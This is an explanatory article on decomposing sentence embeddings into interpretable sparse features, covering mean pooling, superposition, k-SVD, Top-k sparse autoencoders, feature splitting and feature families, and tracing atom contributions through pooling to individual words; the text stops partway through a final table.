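# Decomposing sentence embeddings into interpretable features, and testing the result

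## What a sentence embedding is and what it means to decompose one

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model computes for a sentence so that software can compare its meaning with that of other sentences. The list is a vector, the numbers are its coordinates, and their count is its dimension. Embeddings are used for semantic search, text classification, sorting large collections by topic, and chatbots that look up documents before they answer. No single coordinate has a meaning that people can read. As a result, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in their primer, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, when a search system returns a document, a user cannot tell from the vectors alone whether it matched on meaning, on a related subject or merely on shared words. Decomposing an embedding means rewriting it as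 a weighted sum of a few directions that people can read.

### From a sentence to one vector

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then revise these vectors in turn. Within each layer a step known as attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" comes out differently beside "river" than beside "loan". The last layer outputs one token vector per token. Since longer sentences yield more of them, a further step, pooling, has to combine them into one vector of fixed length. Most often it takes the average (mean pooling):

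s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the token vectors of a sentence with n tokens, and s is the sentence embedding. EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, is a typical recent example. Its 24 layers produce a vector of 768 numbers for each token (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). The model averages these vectors, expands the average to 3,072 numbers with one linear map, and reduces it back to 768 with another.

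Besides the mean of the token vectors, Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried the first token's vector and the largest value in each coordinate, and kept the mean as their default. Models adapted from text generators commonly use the last token's vector, because each token in a text generator receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last one has access to the whole text. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) reports better results with the last token than with the mean for a recommendation system built on such a model. In EmbeddingGemma, where every token has access to every other, the mean scored highest, with an average of 53.6 over the task types of a multilingual benchmark, compared with 52.6 to 53.1 for three alternatives.

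Averaging loses information, because two texts with quite different token vectors can share the same average. A decomposition of the sentence embedding alone cannot recover what was lost. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the loss averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older general-purpose model, and 0.018 for GTE-base, an embedding model derived from BERT. Embedding models tend to place the token vectors of one text close together, so the average represents them well. But the loss was higher for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 (0.313) than for the model it came from (0.242).

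Software compares two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The product u · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Token vectors from a general language model work poorly for this comparison without further training. Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's outputs and found a correlation of 54.81 (on a scale to 100) with human ratings of sentence similarity. Averaging older, fixed word vectors did better, at 61.32. Further training BERT on labelled sentence pairs raised its score to 74.89.

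To search a collection, a system embeds every document once, stores the vectors, embeds each new query and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to it. To cluster texts, it groups those whose vectors lie close together. Embedding each text once is much faster than running a network on every pair. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or some 65 hours, if BERT must read each pair jointly. With embeddings, Reimers and Gurevych needed 10,000 runs and about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines.

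### Why single coordinates are unreadable

Cosine similarity depends only on the angles between embeddings, so rotating all the embeddings in a collection together changes their coordinates but not their similarity scores. Training a model for good cosines therefore does little to align a meaning with a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, rather than with a direction that runs through all the coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a space has no "privileged basis", and give word embeddings as an example.

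The effect is easy to see in word vectors. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with the most extreme values on individual coordinates of GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. One of the strongest coordinates for "mathematics" has "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" among its top words, and is also one of the strongest for "remote". Text embeddings also spread their information across many coordinates. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the coordinates does only minor damage to retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that cutting one large model's vectors to 512 numbers, about 14% of the original, lowered retrieval scores by about 1.5 points. Such results would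 be hard to get if each coordinate had its own meaning.

Rotating an embedding can mix several properties into each coordinate, but the reverse rotation separates them again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two properties stored along perpendicular axes. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates respond to both properties, and rotating back restores the original. However, 768 dimensions have room for only 768 perpendicular directions, and texts plausibly differ in far more ways than that, so rotation alone probably can't give each property its own coordinate.

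Superposition is the proposed explanation for how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "mentions a dog". The network gives features directions that are almost perpendicular, so they overlap slightly. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a high-dimensional space has room for many features. Because of the overlap, a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. This interference stays rare as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

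The smallest example in Shi and colleagues stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. The rule for reading h is that 1 means the first feature, −1 the second and 0 neither. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of texts, both occur together in 0.25%, and the rule recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead networks to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When the features were absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five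 in a pentagon.

These were small networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) found some support in real networks. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, they report that sparse sums of learned directions fit the token embeddings of several language models much better than they fit random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. This evidence covers only single tokens. A sentence embedding averages many token vectors, so more features are probably active in it at once, which makes the sparsity assumption less secure.

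### Dictionary, atom and sparse code

The methods in this field replace the unreadable coordinates with a dictionary D, a collection of m directions d₁ to dₘ. Each direction is an atom, normally of length 1. If superposition holds, m should exceed the dimension of the vectors. A vector x then receives a sparse code z, a list of m weights of which most are zero, and the weighted atoms add up to a rebuilt vector:

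x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ = Dz

Many methods also add a constant vector. The reconstruction error of x is ‖x − x̂‖², the squared length of whatever the atoms miss. The number of active atoms, written ‖z‖₀, counts the weights that are not zero. For a whole collection of vectors with mean x̄, the explained variance is

1 − Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

A value of 1 means the rebuilt vectors match the originals exactly, and 0 means they are no better than replacing every vector with the mean.

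With the atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), the only exact code for x = (2, 1, 1) is x = 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃, which has three active atoms. Adding a fourth atom, a₄ = (0, 1, 1)/√2, allows an exact code with only two, x = 2a₁ + √2 a₄. If only one atom is allowed, the best choice is 2a₁, which leaves a squared error of 2 out of a squared length of 6.

The fourth atom also creates an ambiguity. Four atoms in three dimensions allow infinitely many exact codes, among them 2a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃ + (√2/2)a₄, and reconstruction error cannot choose between them. Sparsity makes the choice. Nobody knows the right atoms in advance either, so the standard procedure, sparse coding, searches for dictionary and codes together by minimising

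Σ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ )

where ‖z‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and λ sets how heavily they count. In the example the weights of the three-atom code add up to 4 and those of the two-atom code to about 3.41, so the penalty favours the shorter code. Other methods cap the number of active atoms directly, and a sparse autoencoder trains a one-layer network to produce the codes. All of them rest on a bet that the shortest description is also the meaningful one. The bet can fail. If the second and third coordinates stood for "red" and "square", and red squares were common in the data, a₄ would save an atom by fusing two properties that a reader would rather keep apart.

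Real codes are much longer than this one. *Word Equations* (2020) restricts its atoms to the vectors of known words and to grammatical properties, so each has a name from the start. Its entry for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × nitrogen − 0.38 × capitalization + 0.3 × fossil and runs to twenty terms. On a much larger scale, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on the internal vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance, so the atoms may miss up to 35% of it. The count of active atoms may also be too high, as it was when Deng and colleagues tested it on artificial data where they knew the true number of active features.

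### Probes and explanations of similarity

An older way to study a vector is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one known property from it. A researcher labels a set of vectors with the property, such as each word's part of speech, trains the probe on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information in a form that this type of classifier can use.

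A probe does not decompose a vector, because it tests only for a property the researcher has named beforehand and leaves the rest of the vector unexplained. It also can't determine which directions make up the vector. In the example above, a linear probe that adds the second and third coordinates of x returns 2 whether x consists of a₂ and a₃ or of a₄ alone. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, also separate probing from decomposition. They use probes to find out which properties token vectors contain, then learn a dictionary to decompose the vectors. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from the presence of information to an account that correctly predicts the network's behavior in new situations, and place a successful probe near the bottom. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that a feature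 is absent. In their example of two features in one number, a linear readout does badly although both features are almost fully recoverable.

Decomposition also differs from explaining a similarity score. Attribution methods trace the cosine between two sentence embeddings back to the input, producing a table with a contribution for each pair of words, one from each sentence. The contributions belong to pairs because the score comes from multiplying two vectors together, so no word contributes to it alone. Opitz and colleagues note that such methods work on existing models without changing them, but require two backward passes through the network per embedding dimension, or 1,536 for a model with 768 dimensions. For the sentences "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", the table might show that the pair "singing" and "singing" raised the score, but it would not list what either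 embedding contains on its own. Tehenan and colleagues point out both this limit and the heavy computation. Set-based methods, another family in the primer, skip the single vector and usually match the token vectors of the two texts directly. Opitz and colleagues doubt that any of these approaches gives the one true explanation of a score, and advise treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

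### From word vectors to language models

Sparse codes for language predate current sentence embeddings. Murphy and colleagues (2012) factorised word co-occurrence counts into sparse codes without negative weights. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted existing word vectors from 300 coordinates to 3,000, of which 91% were zero. They then showed people four words that rank high on one coordinate and an intruder that does not. Across several kinds of word vectors, people spotted the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed a theory that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the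 drawn match). A dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, can approximately recover these sense vectors. Subramanian and colleagues replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder of 1,000 units. Work on whole sentences followed from 2018. In 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to the internal vectors of small language models. The resulting atoms scored as easier to describe than the models' own coordinates, although this advantage had almost vanished by the final layer.

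## Learning atoms from whole-sentence vectors

The most direct way to decompose sentence embeddings leaves the embedding model unchanged. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model and stores one vector per text. An algorithm then learns a dictionary from these vectors alone, so the method also works for commercial models whose internals are secret. The researcher doesn't label texts or name properties beforehand. Older algorithms search for a good code separately for each vector, while newer ones train a sparse autoencoder that produces the code in one step.

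### Classical sparse coding: k-SVD

In sparse coding, the best dictionary and the best codes depend on each other. The k-SVD algorithm, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, improves them in turn. Instead of using the penalty λ‖z‖₁, it limits each code to at most k active atoms.

In the first step, the algorithm keeps the dictionary fixed and looks for codes. Finding the best code is NP-hard, and no known fast method always succeeds, so k-SVD relies on approximations. One of them, matching pursuit, picks the atom with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used k atoms. With x = (2, 1, 1) and the four atoms of the earlier example, it first picks a₁ with weight 2, then a₄ with weight √2, and nothing remains. With x = (0, 3, 2), it first picks a₄ with weight 3.54, which leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5),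 and then a₂ with weight 0.5. This leaves a squared error of 0.25, although 3a₂ + 2a₃ would have been exact.

In the second step, the algorithm improves the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts what the other atoms contribute. The atom should account for what is left, so the algorithm replaces it with the single direction that best fits these remainders and resets its weights to match. It finds this direction with a singular value decomposition, the SVD in the algorithm's name. After updating every atom, it returns to the first step.

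Until recently this was too slow for the data sets that language models produce. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original algorithm would take over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms with k = 20 from 2.6 million vectors produced by Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Their version takes about eight minutes. It computes the dot products between atoms once and reuses them, updates many atoms in parallel, and processes the vectors in batches. On six measures from a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, its dictionaries were roughly as good as those of current autoencoders, except that labels predicted its atoms less well. Many of its atoms were nearly parallel to another atom, which Valentin and colleagues suspect made the labels less predictive.

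They also suggest that two different methods may have reached similar scores because both are close to the best possible result. That may be so, but both methods minimise the same kind of error, and their scores would also be similar if that error were a poor guide to meaning. The tests did not include sentence embeddings. The closest case was image embeddings, with one vector per image. There k-SVD explained 81.7% of the variance with 32 active atoms and a sparse autoencoder 79.4%, and k-SVD's lead was larger on a smaller model with 384 dimensions. Sentence embeddings often have only several hundred dimensions too, so k-SVD would be worth trying on them.

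### The Top-k sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a fixed calculation that it learns from the data. The version that most work on sentence embeddings now uses follows a recipe from OpenAI researchers, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It has three steps:

p = W(x − b)

z = TopK(p)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b from the embedding x and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which has one row per atom, to give each atom a score. The Top-k step keeps the k highest scores as weights and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each atom in D by its weight, sums the results and adds b to produce the reconstruction x̂. Each training step adjusts W, D and b slightly to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖², then rescales the atoms to length 1.

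Earlier sparse autoencoders had no such cap. They set negative scores to zero and added the L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, which makes weights systematically too small. Suppose a vector consists of one atom with weight c. The autoencoder then minimises

(c − z)² + λz

and the minimum lies at z = c − λ/2 (or at zero, if c is smaller than λ/2). With c = 2 and λ = 0.5, the code reports 1.75. Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage by fixing which atoms were active and then searching for the weights that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders with the L1 penalty the weights tended to rise, while in Top-k autoencoders they moved in neither direction on average. Top-k also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active atoms, and a researcher can set that number directly instead of trying out values of λ.

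The drawback is that every text gets exactly k atoms, whether a three-word sentence or a dense abstract. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably suboptimal. A variant called BatchTopK instead keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of texts, so each text gets an average of k atoms. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) used it in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* on about 8.8 million passages from a web search data set.

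Top-k also causes some atoms to stop firing altogether. An atom outside the top k has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the loss and training does not change it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of atoms died this way without countermeasures. To prevent this, they add an auxiliary loss. During training they flag every atom that has not fired for a long time, and compute the error e = x − x̂ that the active atoms leave. They then rebuild this error using only the highest-scoring flagged atoms, which gives ê, and add a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss. This trains the flagged atoms to capture what the active ones miss. The auxiliary loss, combined with starting the encoder rows parallel to the atoms, cut the share of dead atoms to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million.

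An atom that isn't counted as dead can still fire too rarely to be of much use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of only 15 active atoms per input still had a group of atoms that fired extremely rarely, even with the auxiliary loss.

### What a single encoder pass gives up

One multiplication and a sort are much faster than a search, but the resulting code may not be the best one. For x = (0, 3, 2) again, with encoder rows equal to the atoms, the four scores are 0, 3, 2 and 3.54. With k = 2 the code is therefore 3.54a₄ + 3a₂, which adds up to (0, 5.5, 2.5). The squared error is 6.5, against 0.25 for matching pursuit. The encoder counts the second coordinate twice because the two atoms overlap and it scores each one separately. Encoder rows that differ from the atoms can correct some of this, but the same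 rows have to work for every combination of atoms.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a simple encoder, which multiplies the vector by a matrix once and then applies a fixed function to each score, cannot produce every correct code. If the vectors have M dimensions and there are N > M atoms, the scores before that function can vary in only M independent ways, which is too few. The result holds even where a search could recover the codes exactly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accordingly describes the sparse autoencoder as a fast approximation to sparse coding, which matches sparse coding only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code every time.

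It is less clear how much this matters for readable atoms. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt found that sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than the autoencoder. They then trained dictionaries on internal vectors of GPT-2, an older language model, and had another model label the atoms and predict from the labels where they would fire. The predictions were about equally good for the autoencoder and sparse coding, with a median score of about 0.6. An encoder with one extra layer reached 0.83. They suspect they tuned sparse coding badly. Their autoencoders also used the L1 penalty, so the comparison may not apply to Top-k.

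Replacing the encoder with a better search after training may not help much. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), running a search on the autoencoder's own dictionary still did worse than a method that had used search while learning its dictionary, because the autoencoder's atoms were weaker. On real vectors, though, Valentin and colleagues also learned the dictionary by search and gained little over autoencoders. For now, the speed of the encoder's single pass seems to outweigh its drawbacks.

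### Two dictionaries for whole texts

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to train sparse autoencoders on text embeddings. It used abstracts of scientific papers and trained separate dictionaries for astronomy and machine learning. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used single sentences of 5 to 128 words from English Wikipedia.

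| | O'Neill and colleagues | Shin and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 272,000 astronomy and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts | 3.8 million sentences |
| Embedding model | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | E5-large-v2 |
| Dimensions | 1,536 | 1,024 |
| Atoms | 3,072, 6,144 or 9,216 in the main models | 12,288 |
| Active atoms (k) | 16, 32 or 64 in the main models, up to 128 in others | 32 |
| Encoder rows | separate from the atoms | equal to the atoms |
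| Dead atoms after training | none | 0.74% |

In O'Neill and colleagues' three main models, k increases with dictionary size, so a difference between the models could come from either change. They also trained a wider set of models that varies the two separately. Each model was trained on about 13.5 million abstracts, counting repeats, or roughly 50 passes over the astronomy collection and nearly 90 over the smaller one. They counted an atom as dead only if it had not fired during one full pass, so an atom that fires on a single abstract counts as alive.

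The two teams also treated the encoder differently. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' machine-learning models, the cosine between an atom and its encoder row averaged only 0.57, so the best direction for detecting an atom was often quite different from the atom itself. The two tended to be closer when an atom overlapped little with the others. Shin and Kim forced each atom and its encoder row to be equal, to make training more stable. They cite Gao and colleagues for the idea, but that team made the two equal only at the start of training and then let them differ. When the two are equal, the double counting in the example above is hard to avoid.

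Shin and Kim support the claim that their atoms are distinct with the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, which is 0.041. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025. An average over 75 million pairs can also hide many near-duplicates. The largest cosine, μ, matters more for the codes. Valentin and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees recovery of a code if the number of active atoms is below

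½(1 + 1/μ)

For 12,288 atoms in 1,024 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.03, so the theorem guarantees correct codes only for at most 17 active atoms, fewer than the 32 in use. Codes with more active atoms may still be correct.

The atoms also differ widely in how often they fire. With 32 of 12,288 atoms active per sentence, the average atom fires on 0.26% of sentences, or about 10,000 of them. Shin and Kim report a median of about 0.001%, or about 38 sentences. A minority of very common atoms must therefore account for most activations, while at least half the atoms are for rare topics. This makes decompositions harder to read, because Park and colleagues found that the most common atoms tend to be abstract and harder to interpret. They give common atoms less weight when they show a decomposition to people.

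### What the atoms look like

With that adjustment, Park and colleagues decompose a web passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s. The strongest atom, labeled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", has a weight of 5.80. Four weaker atoms, with weights between 1.35 and 1.62, represent income, the culture and fashion of the 1960s and 70s, inflation, and salary trends. A reader could get a fair idea of the passage from this list alone.

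Many atoms in the scientific dictionaries stand for research topics, such as the cosmic microwave background or arithmetic in transformers. Some span several topics, such as the astronomy atom "Critique or refutation of theories", which fires most strongly on papers about string theory, star clusters and primordial black holes that each argue against a claim. Shin and Kim's atoms include ones for the punk band the Ramones, rhyme schemes, the number 21 and sentences with "there is".

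Other atoms follow the spelling of a word more than its meaning. Shin and Kim's atom 1427 fires for "Ajax", whether the sentence is about the Dutch football club, a British warship or the Greek hero. Another fires for both Rosetta, which is translation software, and Rosemont Elementary, a school. O'Neill and colleagues present "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" as one of their most interpretable atoms, but two of its top three papers are about the Gibbs algorithm and Gibbs distributions, so the atom may follow the name "Gibbs" more than the sampling method. They also compared the two scientific dictionaries and found ten pairs of atoms that pointed in almost the same direction but represented largely unrelated concepts. In one pair, one atom represented substructure in dark matter and the other represented subgraphs.

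Shin and Kim mark the Ajax atom as polysemantic, meaning that it represents several unrelated things, and by that standard the decomposition has failed. But the atom could instead represent one thing, that the sentence contains the name "Ajax". Each sentence has 32 active atoms, and if one of the others stands for football or for ships, the code as a whole still separates the three uses. Deciding between these readings would require knowing which other atoms are active in these sentences, and Shin and Kim list only the sentences.

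### Feature splitting

The atoms in a dictionary also depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same vectors, several narrower atoms often replace a broad atom from the smaller one, which is called feature splitting. O'Neill and colleagues traced it by matching each atom in a larger dictionary to the atom in a smaller one with the highest cosine similarity. Their astronomy dictionaries have an atom for periodicity at all three sizes, and the larger ones add more specific related atoms. The atom for "quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars" (a blazar is a type of very bright galactic core) appears only in the largest.

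Matching by cosine can also suggest splits that never happened. The closest match in the smaller dictionaries for both "Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi Models" (a family of cosmological models) and "Lyman Break Galaxies" (a class of distant galaxies) was "Luminous Blue Variables" (a type of star). O'Neill and colleagues suspect that these atoms matched because of their similar abbreviations, LTB, LBG and LBV. The LTB and LBG atoms probably represent new concepts that the smaller dictionaries were too small to include.

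In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that atoms do not keep splitting as dictionaries grow. If they did, no dictionary size would give the right atoms, and a list of atoms would reflect the researcher's settings as much as the embeddings. They assume that each embedding is exactly a sparse sum of underlying features, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that still rebuilds every vector exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some text. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones, and that growing it adds rarer ones.

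Their intuition applies to the fused atom for "red" and "square" discussed earlier. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort with a single word, "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, which removes the advantage. Fused atoms therefore help only when the two things rarely appear apart. If they always appear together, no method can separate them.

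Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one. Some broad atoms disappeared at middle sizes and came back at larger ones alongside their narrower versions, as the theory predicts. In three hierarchies they checked, including geography and species, the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms recovered every level best. O'Neill and colleagues used far smaller dictionaries, so some of the splitting they saw may not persist in larger ones.

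Atoms are less stable across different texts. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections, between 26% and 59% of atoms matched. O'Neill and colleagues found close matches between astronomy and machine learning for only a small minority of atoms, mostly where the fields overlap. This is consistent with the theory, which implies that a small dictionary should hold whatever is common in its own collection. A dictionary trained on abstracts is therefore not a general inventory of what the embedding model represents.

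### Feature families

Broad and narrow atoms can also sit side by side in one dictionary. Shin and Kim's has an atom for the critical reception of media in general and another for the reception of music. O'Neill and colleagues call such a group a feature family, with a broad parent and narrower children, and find families from the atoms that fire together:

1. Keep only atoms whose labels predict well where they fire.
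2. For each pair of atoms i and j, count the abstracts that activate both, and divide by the number that activate i. Drop the link if the result is below 0.1.
3. From the remaining links, build a maximum spanning tree, which is the strongest set of links that contains no loops.
4. Point each link from the more frequent atom to the rarer one. Every atom that no link points to is the root of a family, and the atoms reachable from it are the members.
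5. Remove the parents and repeat, three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside the larger ones. Merge duplicates, meaning families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

One family in the astronomy dictionary, "Machine Learning", includes atoms for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression. The typical family has five to seven members. To check whether a family is coherent, O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write one description of the whole family and tested how well it predicted which abstracts activate the members. Only 23% to 41% of atoms belonged to a family that passed, and most of the low-scoring families looked accidental. Larger dictionaries were not consistently better organised. As the dictionaries grew, the share of atoms in passing families fell from 36% to 24% in astronomy but rose from 23% to 41% in machine learning.

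Steps 3 and 4 would produce a tree from any set of linked atoms, so the tree shape is not evidence of a hierarchy. A better test is whether children fire with their parent much more often than with each other. In astronomy they did, by a factor of 7 to 12. In machine learning the factor was 1.2 to 3.5, and it was lowest in the largest model, where 41% of atoms belonged to a coherent family. The atoms in that model's families share a subject, but they fire with each other almost as often as with the supposed parent.

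## Learning atoms from token vectors and following them through pooling

A dictionary learned from whole-sentence vectors can show that a sentence activates an atom for rhyme schemes, but not which words were responsible. Tehenan and colleagues instead learned the atoms from token vectors, before the model averages them into a sentence embedding. Each token vector is represented as a weighted sum of atoms, so an atom's weight in the sentence embedding is its average weight over the tokens. A reader can therefore trace that weight back to individual words.

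### The supervised dictionary

Tehenan and colleagues ran three embedding models on 20,000 sentences (just over 140,000 tokens) from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. An automatic parser labelled each word with its part of speech and its dependency relation, the grammatical link (such as subject or adjectival modifier) between it and the word it depends on. Probes confirmed that the token vectors contain both properties, mostly in a form a linear classifier can use.

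Unlike the whole-sentence dictionaries, this method uses labels in training. Tehenan and colleagues describe the loss in words. For one token it amounts to

‖x − Dz‖² + α₁C(part of speech) + α₂C(dependency relation) + α₃‖e − ê‖² + α₄‖z‖₁

Here x is the token vector from the last layer and z is its code. C is the cross-entropy of a small classifier that predicts the label from z, and it grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The vector e is the word's static vector, which the model looks up before processing any context, and ê is its reconstruction from z. The four α values weight the terms.

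The familiar reconstruction term ‖x − Dz‖² makes the atoms cover the directions in which token vectors vary most, regardless of what those directions mean.

The two classification terms affect the atoms only indirectly, because the classifiers take the code as input. The encoder learns to give nouns and verbs different codes, and the atoms are then used to rebuild the vectors from those codes. This favours atoms that specialise in a grammatical class, so finding an atom for adjectives is less surprising here than in a dictionary trained without labels.

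The static term keeps the word's identity in the code. "Bank" has the same static vector beside "river" as beside "loan", so the code must retain something both uses share to rebuild that vector. Tehenan and colleagues added this term to separate a word's fixed representation from what the context changes. It probably also makes the atoms more lexical.

The last term is the usual L1 penalty for sparsity. Tehenan and colleagues also set the number of active atoms per token to five.

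An automated search set the α values separately for each embedding model, and the values were quite different. The weight on part of speech was 0.83 in a dictionary for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.21 in a dictionary for multilingual E5. Differences between the two sets of atoms may therefore reflect the training settings as much as the models.

The dictionaries are also very small. Most of the analysis uses one with 64 atoms for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose vectors have 384 dimensions, even though superposition was the reason for wanting more atoms than dimensions. A dictionary this small can avoid the ambiguity of larger ones, because a vector has at most one exact code as long as no atom is a linear combination of the others. But 64 atoms span at most 64 dimensions, so every code misses whatever lies outside that subspace.

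### Why mean pooling passes through

Suppose the dictionary rebuilds each of a sentence's n token vectors exactly, so that token t has the vector

xₜ = zₜ₁d₁ + zₜ₂d₂ + … + zₜₘdₘ

Because every token uses the same atoms, collecting the terms of the average by atom gives

s = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ = z̄₁d₁ + z̄₂d₂ + … + z̄ₘdₘ, where z̄ₖ = (1/n) Σₜ zₜₖ

This holds however the encoder finds the codes, because the derivation only requires the decoder to be linear. If the decoder also adds a constant vector b, b appears once in s.

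When the codes are inexact, each token vector has a reconstruction error eₜ, and the error in the sentence embedding is the average of these errors. Its squared length is at most the average squared length of the token errors. Averaging largely cancels errors that point in unrelated directions, but it doesn't reduce errors that all tokens share, such as those caused by a direction missing from the dictionary.

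The result also holds for models that apply further linear steps to the average. If M is the combined effect of EmbeddingGemma's two linear maps, for example, the final embedding is the sum of z̄ₖMdₖ, so the weights z̄ₖ stay the same and each atom dₖ becomes Mdₖ. Scaling an embedding to length 1 only divides all the weights by the same number.

Tehenan and colleagues merge the pieces of a split word into one vector, but the embedding model averages over the pieces, so the two averages differ slightly. For example, a rare name split into four pieces counts four times in the model's average and once in theirs. Weighting each word by its number of pieces would remove most of the difference.

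### How much each atom contributes

The average weight z̄ₖ alone doesn't show how important an atom is to the embedding, because atoms can overlap or partly cancel. Tehenan and colleagues therefore multiply it by the inner product of the atom with the sentence embedding:

aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

An atom scores high if the tokens use it a lot and it points in the same general direction as the embedding. When the reconstruction is exact, these contributions add up to the squared length of s:

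Σₖ aₖ = (Σₖ z̄ₖdₖ) · s = s · s = ‖s‖²

Dividing each aₖ by ‖s‖² turns it into a share.

Take two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence of three words with the codes (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The average code is (1, 0.67), so the embedding is

s = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.53)

The inner products with s are 1.4 for d₁ and 1.27 for d₂. The contributions are 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 and 0.67 × 1.27 = 0.84, which add up to 2.24, the squared length of s. The first atom contributes about 62% and the second about 38%.

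The same calculation works for single words, because z̄ₖ is just a sum over them. Word t contributes zₜₖ(dₖ · s)/n through atom k:

| | Code | Through d₁ | Through d₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (2, 0) | 41.6% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Word 2 | (0, 1) | 0% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
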